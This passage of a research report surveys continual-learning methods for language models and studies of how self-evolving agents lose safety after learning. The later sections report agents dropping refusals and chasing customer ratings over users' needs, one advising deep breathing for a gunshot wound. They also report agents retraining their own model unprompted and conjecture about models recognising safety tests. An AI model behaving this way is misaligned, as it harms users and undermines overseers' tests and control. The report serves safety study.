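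In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had to absorb passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions. The model wrote a list of implications of each passage, trained a LoRA adapter on the list, and answered the questions without seeing the passage again. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with one passage at a time and with 200 passages together, and compared several kinds of training material:

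| Training material | Correct answers, one passage (%) | Correct answers, 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's notes, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and Qwen's notes, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. With RL, a small model learned to write notes that taught it slightly more than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It still got more than half of the questions wrong, although the base model could have understood the passages if they had been in its context.

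The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples, such as by rotating them, and which training settings to use. SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before RL and 0 per cent when the model only saw the examples in its context. The evaluation used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the small model could solve with the right training settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

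Scoring a single self-edit in SEAL is slow because the system has to fine-tune and test a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of RL on 50 passages required 750 such trials and took about six hours on two H100 chips. SEAL overtook the notes from GPT-4.1 after two rounds, and further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a stream of passages and updated its weights after each one. Its scores on earlier passages fell gradually as updates accumulated, but did not collapse.

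*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly, as any executable procedure that a system specifies for changing its future version. This could include code that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model. But in the paper's experiments, as in SEAL, the model chooses only the training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

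### Learning while reading

SEAL's updates are meant to last, whereas test-time training usually means temporary changes that a model makes to its weights while working on one input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to long documents. An ordinary language model uses full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, so each token takes more computation as the document grows. The paper's model looks back over only the latest 8,000 tokens and stores the gist of everything earlier in its weights.

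It reads in batches of about 1,000 tokens. Within each batch it predicts every next token and measures its error, and then it updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the error

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A document of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. When the model is generating text, it trains on its own output each time it fills a batch.

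A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's knowledge. Tandon and colleagues update only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. They also add a second feed-forward layer to each of those blocks and keep it fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

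Updating an ordinary model this way does little good, at least in the researchers' small demonstration. They therefore prepare the model during pre-training through meta-learning, or learning to learn. They treat each training text as if it were a new document. The model updates itself as it reads, and the training algorithm then looks for starting weights that would have made those updates more useful.

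With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, and kept this advantage up to 128,000 tokens. It was also 2.7 times as fast at that length. But it recalled details poorly. When the researchers hid a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens, it found the key 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the full-attention model. A model with the same 8,000-token window but without the updates scored 7 per cent, so the updates had not helped the model find the key.

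The changes last for one document, and the next starts from the original weights. An operator could save the updated weights for a later session, but Tandon and colleagues did not design the method for that. Even temporary changes complicate evaluation. If a test question and its answer together fill less than one batch, the weights do not update, and the evaluator has tested only the starting weights.

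### Nested Learning: fast and slow weights

In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which some weights change often and others rarely. They point out that the parts of an ordinary language model adapt at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token but retains nothing afterwards, while the feed-forward layers retain what they learned in training but don't change after it ends. Their architecture, Hope, adds speeds in between with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. Each block adds up its adjustments over its interval and applies them together at the end.

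The fast blocks can learn new material quickly, and the slow ones preserve older knowledge. If an update overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can help restore it. Hope also contains a memory that sets its own learning rate and training targets as it reads, so part of the learning procedure changes along with the weights.

Whether knowledge survives a session depends on the design. In one variant, the faster blocks reset to their starting state when the context ends, and knowledge lasts longer only if the system passes it to the slower levels. Behrouz and colleagues class most existing test-time training as a form of learning from context, because the model loses what it learned when the context ends.

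They tested a version of this memory system on Llama 3 by training existing models of up to 8 billion weights on another 15 billion tokens. In one task, the model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Ordinary learning from context failed badly once the model had to handle both. With three additional levels of memory, the model almost matched the scores that ordinary learning from context had reached on each language separately.

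The full Hope architecture, trained from scratch with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 53.4 for a standard model of the same size. But the standard model scored higher on all six tests of recalling facts from a text the model had just been given, in one case by 67.3 to 41.9.

Behrouz and colleagues conclude that such a model has no clear border between training and test time, only periods when it receives information and periods when it is isolated from it. A rule that imposes duties "during training" would then apply either all the time or at no identifiable time. Their own experiments still had a clear border, because they trained the models on a fixed number of tokens and then tested them. The border would disappear only if an operator let the slow weights keep changing after release.

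### A 120-billion-weight model trained on one problem

The experiments so far have used models far smaller than frontier models. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights. They trained the model on a single unsolved problem at a time, hoping to beat the best known solution.

In each step, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates an adapter. A run lasts 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500. New attempts often build on earlier solutions, which the system selects with a rule adapted from AlphaGo Zero's search.

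Ordinary RL raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore weight each attempt in proportion to *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is its score and *β* controls how strongly training favours higher-scoring attempts. With *β* = 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 1.

The method set records on almost all the problems it was tested on. For one type of graphics chip, it produced a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. On a problem about overlapping sets that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. That improvement is about 16 times as large as the previous AI record's improvement on the human one, which was 0.000003.

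For all these problems, a computer can calculate a score that rises gradually as the solution improves. This lets the model learn from partial success, which a simple pass or fail would not allow. The improvement is also limited to one problem. The researchers want to keep the solution, and the method does not try to preserve the model's other abilities.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

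A system that keeps its updates has to learn new tasks without losing what it learned before. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. After training on the old task, *w* is 1 and the old error is 0. If the model is then trained only on the new task, the updates reduce the new error without regard to the old one. They move *w* to 3, and the old error rises to 4.

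Real models have billions of weights, and training can usually find settings that work for both tasks, provided it favors such settings. According to Transformer, researchers first observed the problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models may forget more. Human brains seem to avoid the problem partly by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and fairly separately from one another, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

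**Replay** mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the one-weight model, training on equal amounts of both would settle at *w* = 2, with an error of 1 on each task. AlphaGo Zero used a form of replay when it trained on its latest 500,000 games instead of only the newest 25,000, and Silver and colleagues saw no catastrophic forgetting. For a general-purpose model, the developer has to keep suitable old data, pay to train on it again, and know which abilities need protecting. If nobody includes examples of refusing dangerous requests, replay won't preserve the refusals.

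Adapters let a developer restore the old model by removing the added weights. They suit small changes better than large ones. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says it would take an unwieldy number of them to produce a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters also don't prevent forgetting while they are in use. SEAL made its updates through LoRA adapters and still lost earlier passages.

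Nested Learning uses **separate fast and slow weights**, and Tandon and colleagues use a simpler version of this approach by adding fixed layers. It is hard to decide what should move from the fast weights to the slow ones. If too little moves, the system forgets what it learned, and if too much moves, it may still overwrite older knowledge.

As another remedy, Zweiger and colleagues suggest lowering SEAL's reward for any self-edit that damages performance on earlier tasks. This would require more tests after every update, and testing is already the most computationally demanding part of the system.

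### Compounding gains or a plateau

Even a system that forgot nothing might soon stop improving if each improvement made the next one harder to get. Suppose the first round of a loop adds 4 points to a model's score and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed 8 points. If each improvement instead makes the next one easier, so that each round adds 10 per cent more than the last, ten rounds will add about 64 points and the gains will keep growing.

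AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that a system can improve a long way from its own output, since it went from random play to well beyond any human by training on its own games. It could keep improving because its search kept finding better moves than the network alone, and the rules always identified the winner correctly. Language models can meet the first condition to some extent, because they tend to do better when they reason for longer. In mathematics and programming, they can often meet the second as well, by checking a proof or running the code.

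SEAL looks more like the case in which the gains shrink. Its model got better at writing notes, and so at learning, which is closer to strict self-improvement than getting better at Go is. But most of the benefit came in two rounds. Zweiger and colleagues think the model quickly settled on a good style, breaking a passage into simple facts, which left little to gain from better notes.

SEAL also relied on questions with known answers. Most documents don't come with such questions, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own while it can still see the text. That would provide far more training data, but the same model would write both the questions and the training text. If it misread the passage, the mistake could appear in both, and the system would reward the model for learning it.

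Users can supply judgements that do not come from the model. Cursor's experience suggests that this feedback is useful but weak. Live retraining improved Composer by a few per cent, and the model learned to raise its reward without doing better work. More users would make the measurements more precise but would not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

A compounding loop is therefore plausible where a computer can check results accurately and with little compute. In other work, gains from a model's own output will probably level off until developers find better ways to judge that output. The main uncertainty is how far skills learned in one field carry over to others. Even a loop that worked only for code could have wide effects, because much of AI research is writing and testing code, and better programs might lead to better methods of learning in other fields.

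### How soon frontier models could learn this way

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. The publication Transformer, which reports both remarks, also cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought the field was three to five major papers away from a solution.

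The technical case for optimism is that these methods reuse familiar parts. SEAL uses ordinary fine-tuning, and Tandon and colleagues kept most of the standard architecture. Behrouz and colleagues converted existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a fairly large model through a commercial service for a few hundred dollars. A frontier laboratory could try any of these methods at a much larger scale without publishing the results.

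Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. People still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model to update and when. Liu wants a system that collects its own data from new experiences and works out what problem it is trying to solve. Google's tests did not examine whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was still far from being usable on anything but toy tasks, because it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. The Llama experiments used more weights, but only up to 8 billion. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

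None of these experiments shows a general-purpose model improving for months through ordinary use while keeping its old abilities. But they show each necessary part working separately, on a small scale or in a narrow field, so a frontier developer might combine them fairly quickly. Some observers think developers may not need to combine them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects simply scaling up present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

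Transformer reports that Yejin Choi, who co-wrote both *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* and *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, warned at Davos that learning after release could invalidate earlier safety tests. Choi also said that machine-learning students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin".

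## Self-evolving agents: safety tests before and after learning

Researchers can check whether learning makes a safety test result out of date by giving a system the same test before and after it learns. They have done this mostly with self-evolving agents, which are AI agents that use the results of their own work to change how they operate. Some retrain their model, but many keep the model frozen and revise the notes, tools or instructions it uses.

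### Four ways an agent can change itself

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways an agent can change itself: training its own model, adding to its memory, acquiring tools, and rearranging its workflow (the series of model calls it uses to complete a task). The researchers took existing systems that others had designed to get better at ordinary work and checked how those systems handled harmful requests.

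Three of the routes share a test, RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious programs such as viruses and ransomware. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the responses. A response counted as a refusal only if the agent clearly declined and wrote no code.

| What changed | Model | Refusals before learning (%) | Refusals after learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 31.3 | 0.6 |
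| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 36.3 | 5.6 |

The two systems with frozen weights lost at least as many refusals as the two that retrained. Three of the four refused only about a third of the requests before learning, so the memory result is the most striking.

**Self-training.** The first two models learned through Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. A computer checks the answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues also tested two general-purpose Qwen models trained this way. On HarmBench, a set of 400 varied harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points in all four models, even though the problems they had set themselves contained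 nothing explicitly harmful.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, so the loss accumulated over many updates. Safety training afterwards recovered only part of it. In one model, the share of safe responses had fallen from 64 per cent to 59.5, and the extra training raised it to 62.75.

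The general-purpose models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a larger decline in models that started by refusing 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, they refused about 70 to 75 per cent. The pattern was similar in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and under two training algorithms. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps, after which the refusal rate levelled off.

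Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. On 140 risky tasks, the rate at which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent after training. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent for phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent for CAPTCHAs. The tasks are divided among ten categories, so each category's figure is based on a small number of tasks and is less reliable than the overall rise.

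**Memory.** A coding agent running on the 480-billion-weight model worked through 50 programming problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Adding those summaries to its context cut its refusal rate by 45 percentage points. Successful attacks rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because more than half of the responses that replaced refusals fell short of a working attack. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9 per cent.

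An agent can also learn to pursue high ratings at the expense of its actual task. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and customer ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of 2025. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the kind of action that had earned high ratings instead of the one that served the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases. The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the experiment measures how easily a model can be misled, not how often real memories would mislead it.

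They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By conversation 60, its safety score had fallen sharply. The score came from only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but a test at conversation 50 would not have predicted the agent's behaviour ten conversations later.

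A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that solved the most programming problems. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three answers and then picked one. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, including more harmful ones. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always picks an answer over a refusal. If the attempts were independent, all three would be refusals 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request are not independent, but it suggests that a workflow can remove most refusals even when the model is as likely as before to refuse in any single attempt.

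The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents using eight different models created a tool for a harmless task and then had a chance to reuse it in a riskier one. They acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 56 to 76 per cent across models. The experiment shows that agents often write and use insecure tools, but it doesn't show that learning made them less safe, because there was no score from before they made the tools.

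### Harmless memories and unsafe actions

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at memory. Their agents never changed the model's weights. They extracted short lessons from completed tasks, stored them, and retrieved the three most relevant ones to help with a new task. In one version, Agent Workflow Memory, the researchers filled the memory in advance and did not update it, while in the other, ReasoningBank, the agent kept adding lessons as it worked.

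All the lessons came from harmless tasks. The web agents practised on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other services, and the household agents practised on 269 chores in a simulated home. Zhao and colleagues then gave them separate sets of harmful instructions: 100 from BrowserART and 657 from Agent-SafetyBench for the web, and 269 from SafeAgentBench for the home. The attack success rate is the share of these tests in which the agent behaved unsafely, as judged by GPT-4o. These are the rates, in per cent, before and after the agents received a memory filled in advance:

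| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
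| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small. On BrowserART, Claude gave six more unsafe responses out of 100 after learning, which could be chance on its own. But the rate of unsafe responses rose in all 21 comparisons, which chance is unlikely to explain.

A longer context can by itself make a model perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37 per cent with no memory, 51 per cent with a memory that grew during use, and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the content of the lessons.

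The lessons mostly explained how to complete tasks. Three annotators read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had followed a generic procedure, or a step that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something in a kitchen. In other cases, the measured loss of safety reflected a gain in competence, because the memory had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly and it could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These made up at most 17 per cent of the cases on BrowserART but 18 to 39 per cent on SafeAgentBench.

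Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. Zhao and colleagues also added memories of harmful tasks that the agents had refused. This largely prevented the increase in attacks, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks.

In agents with a growing memory, most of the rise in attack success rate came early, and the rate then stayed high. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose only from about 52 to 55 per cent and did not return to its starting level.

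### What a rule about weights would miss

A rule that required a new safety test only after a change to the weights would never have applied to Zhao and colleagues' agents, because their model files were identical before and after learning. A threshold on training compute would not have caught the change either, because an agent writes and reads its notes through inference, which does not count as training compute.

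The experiments partly support the view of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a harmful memory is easier to remove than a harmful change to the weights. If only the memory has changed, an operator can wipe it and get the original agent back, whereas further training restored only part of the safety lost through Absolute Zero. But deleting one bad entry requires knowing which one it is, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments there was no bad entry to find. Wiping the whole memory would also remove the useful skills the agent had learned.

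The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats weights, memory, tools and workflow as parts of a single state, and argues that safety needs checking whenever any part changes and again when the agent reuses the changed part. This requirement would cover every experiment described here, but also an assistant that saves a customer's preferred date format. A regulator who adopted it would therefore have to decide which changes were too minor to test.

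### When an evaluation expires

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that a safety evaluation is no longer valid once a model learns from its users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

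CodeBot could drift in three ways. Its abilities could change, for example if it learned about exploits from security researchers discussing them legitimately. It could become less likely to refuse. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, so a model that learns from user satisfaction may start to give way more often. And it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more carefully than ordinary users' questions.

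The loss of refusals has the strongest experimental support, although the cause in the experiments was different. CodeBot becomes more compliant because users push back. In the studies of self-training and memory, models refused less often after practising on programming problems or household chores, without any pushback. Pressure from users might add to the effect, but these experiments did not measure it.

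The evidence on dangerous abilities is indirect. AFlow's workflow raised the rate of successful attacks on RedCode-Gen from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent, and some of Zhao and colleagues' agents completed harmful tasks they had previously failed. In both cases, the agents made better use of what the model could already do. Neither study tested whether a model had learned dangerous knowledge it had lacked, as CodeBot does from its conversations with the security researchers. A model trained on such conversations would probably learn something from them, but how much is unknown.

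The idea that a model would learn through use to recognise tests remains conjecture. Cursor's Federico Cassano said that models can sometimes tell when they are in an artificial environment, but that is not evidence that serving customers makes them better at it. If it did, comparing test results before and after learning would stop working, because the model would behave well both times. Testing more often might make matters worse, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the tests could become part of what the model learns from.

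It also describes an evaluation as having a half-life, which suggests steady decay, but the experiments show less regular patterns. Refusals fell quickly during early self-training and then levelled off, while the customer-service agent changed abruptly after one refund. If products behave similarly, they would need the most frequent tests just after learning begins, and a long stable record would be only limited evidence that an agent with a growing memory will remain safe.

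Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older example of a public system that soon produced output its developer had not intended. Microsoft introduced Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, and by that Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the bot's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay is poor evidence about continual learning in particular, because the apology does not establish whether Tay's weights had changed, and a bot can also produce such posts by storing or repeating what users tell it.

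### From experiments to products

The self-training experiments used models much smaller than those in leading products, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Tests on newer models reduce this concern but don't remove it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2. Each ran a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant could revise its instructions, memory or tools, but its weights stayed fixed.

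Das and colleagues criticised the Misevolve study for not separating the effects of learning from chance, and paired each learning assistant with an identical one that did not learn. In 3,435 attempts by each group, the learning assistants broke a safety rule 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the others 833 times (24 per cent). Learning also raised the share of final test tasks the assistants completed from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. In one failure, an assistant had built a tool that hid private details only when asked, though it should have hidden them by default.

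These rates probably exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues used an automated search that rewrote the tasks to find cases where the learning assistant failed and its twin did not. They acknowledge that these cases may not be representative. The results are good evidence that learning can cause such failures in recent models, but weaker evidence of how common the failures are.

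A more important difference is that a commercial developer can test each update before releasing it. AFlow kept whichever workflow solved the most programming problems, with no safety test along the way. Any developer who measured refusals as well as programming ability would notice a drop in refusals from 99 to 54 per cent.

A developer who compared each version only with the one before could still miss gradual losses. A fall of 25 points over 500 training steps averages 0.05 points a step, which is less than the 0.25 points that a single changed answer moves the score on a test with 400 requests.

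The check also has to use evidence that can distinguish a safe update from an unsafe one. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a simple grid world without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two proposed updates get the agent to its destination in the same number of moves and with the same score, but one makes it knock the sushi aside. A checker that sees only the score and the number of moves can't tell the two updates apart, wherever its passing mark is set.

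DoppelVet searches for an alternative update that looks the same to the existing checker but leads to visibly different behaviour. It runs both updates from the same starting point and asks a language model which is less safe. In grid worlds, this cut the share of runs in which safety worsened at some point during ten updates, from 30.39 per cent to 0.43 per cent. That is a very good result, but these worlds are small and a computer can replay every move. Duan and colleagues also tried the method on customer-service agents, where the score for detecting harmful updates rose from 0.681 to 0.826, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the grid worlds, it rose from 0.762 to 0.940.

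Checks can also reject good updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate at which agents kept harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 per cent. The verdict at the time of the update matched later results on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time. A company under commercial pressure might well loosen a check that made it miss one improvement in six.

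Any such check also depends on updates going through it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which agents doing routine software maintenance sometimes retrained their own underlying model without being told to.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether a self-improving loop can stay safe from cycle to cycle without human involvement. Commercial products can keep people involved. Cursor's staff could correct Composer's habit of asking too many questions because they were tracking how often it edited code. A company would need similar measurements of refusals and other safety behaviour to catch losses like those in these experiments.

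## Microsoft and Fireworks: the machines that serve users also generate training data

Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions, and the agents in the safety experiments learned as they worked. If it becomes normal for AI systems to learn while in use, inspectors will need to know whether the machines that serve users can also train models.

The same type of chip can usually both serve a model and train it. Microsoft, for example, used Nvidia's GB300 both to run and to train MAI-Thinking-1 during RL. Clusters built for serving differ from training clusters mainly in how much memory their chips can pool and how quickly separate groups of chips can exchange data. These differences matter less in RL, because many of the chips only have to run the model.

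### What training needs that serving does not

A chip serves a user by running forward passes, multiplying the input by the weights, layer by layer, to produce the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. This takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, because the chip traces the error back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it, but that would not prevent anyone from training on the chips used for serving.

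Serving and training differ more in the memory they need. A server stores each weight in 1 or 2 bytes. A common training setup needs 16: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages used to set the size of each adjustment. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up 0.67 to 1.34 terabytes (TB) when it is serving users and 10.7 TB when a developer trains all of it. On chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, serving it takes at least 9 chips and training it takes at least 135, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations or the intermediate results of training.

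Training and serving differ most in how much the machines communicate. Developers usually train many copies of a model on different data, and after each step the copies combine their gradients so that they stay identical. Copies that serve users don't need to exchange anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1. Its gradients come to about 1.34 TB per step, so if a step takes 10 seconds, each copy has to send about 134 GB a second and receive as much. A serving node, meaning a group of closely linked chips, might have 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second. At 2 bytes per token, that is about 1.4 MB of text a second, roughly 100,000 times less than each training copy sends.

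An adapter narrows the gap considerably. If a developer freezes DeepSeek-R1 and trains an adapter with 1 per cent as many weights, or 6.7 billion, the chips still have to trace the error back through the whole model, but they don't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Serving | Training a 1% adapter | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token, in forward passes | 1 | about 2 | about 3 |
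| Memory for weights and training data about them | 0.67–1.34 TB | 0.78–1.45 TB | 10.7 TB |
| Data each node sends | about 1.4 MB a second | 13.4 GB per step (1.3 GB a second) | 1.34 TB per step (134 GB a second) |

The adapter adds at most 16 per cent to the memory needed for serving alone. If one node does all the training, the adapter requires no communication between nodes because there are no other copies to synchronise with.

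A node with enough memory could train the full model alone in the same way. Seventy-two chips with 192 GB each have 13.8 TB in total, more than the 10.7 TB required. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that a limit on traffic between nodes would not prevent such training, but the training would be slow. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the node would take about 4.4 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A single serving node could still fine-tune a frontier model, because fine-tuning usually needs about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and the node could do 1 per cent of 10²⁵ operations in 16 days.

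### Most of the chips in Microsoft's largest RL run did inference

An RL run divides the work between generators, which produce rollouts, and a trainer, which uses the scored rollouts to adjust the weights. The generators perform ordinary inference. They hold no gradients and do not need to communicate with one another.

Microsoft's largest RL job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,864 chips. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), 4,096 of them (84 per cent) generated rollouts and the other 768 trained the model. Microsoft had pre-trained the underlying model, which has about a trillion weights, on roughly 8,000 chips of an earlier type. All of those chips took part in training, so about ten times as many chips computed gradients in pre-training as in RL.

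For each problem, the generators first made 16 attempts. If the share of correct answers fell within a chosen range, they made 128 more. Otherwise, Microsoft dropped the problem, because a model learns little from a task it always solves or always fails. The trainer sent new weights to the generators every few steps. Microsoft dedicated the 4,096 chips to the RL job, so they did not also serve customers. But the generators ran on SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and their work closely resembled serving users.

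Smaller experiments show how much the division can vary. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained open models on programming tasks and measured how long the trainer had to wait for rollouts:

| Model | Generator chips | Trainer chips | Trainer's time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 192 | 64 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second setup | 64 | 32 | 60% |
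| Qwen3-235B Instruct, later stages | 24 | 48 | 30–60% |

The generators were too slow in all four runs, so the chip counts understate how much inference the trainers could have used. GLM-5's trainer could process samples five times as fast as its 128 generator chips supplied them. Keeping it busy would have required about 640 generator chips, a ratio of 5 generator chips to 1 trainer chip. In the first run, the trainer could handle 2.75 samples a second but received 1.95, which implies a balanced ratio of about 4 to 1. Both ratios are close to Microsoft's 5.3 to 1.

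Other published figures measure time. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts rollouts at more than 90 per cent of an RL run's duration. Fireworks AI's *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale* gives 70 to 80 per cent for runs in which the trainer waits for each batch of rollouts to finish. Fireworks sells rollout capacity, so it benefits from a high number. Neither figure shows rollouts' share of the calculations, because a chip can spend a long time generating text while doing few calculations.

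In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano called it a "myth" that RL inherently needs more inference than training, and said the idea arose because open-source inference programs are badly optimised. Generating a token takes one forward pass and training on it takes the equivalent of three, so a perfectly efficient system should need only one generator chip for every three trainer chips. Microsoft's ratio of generator chips to trainer chips is 16 times as high.

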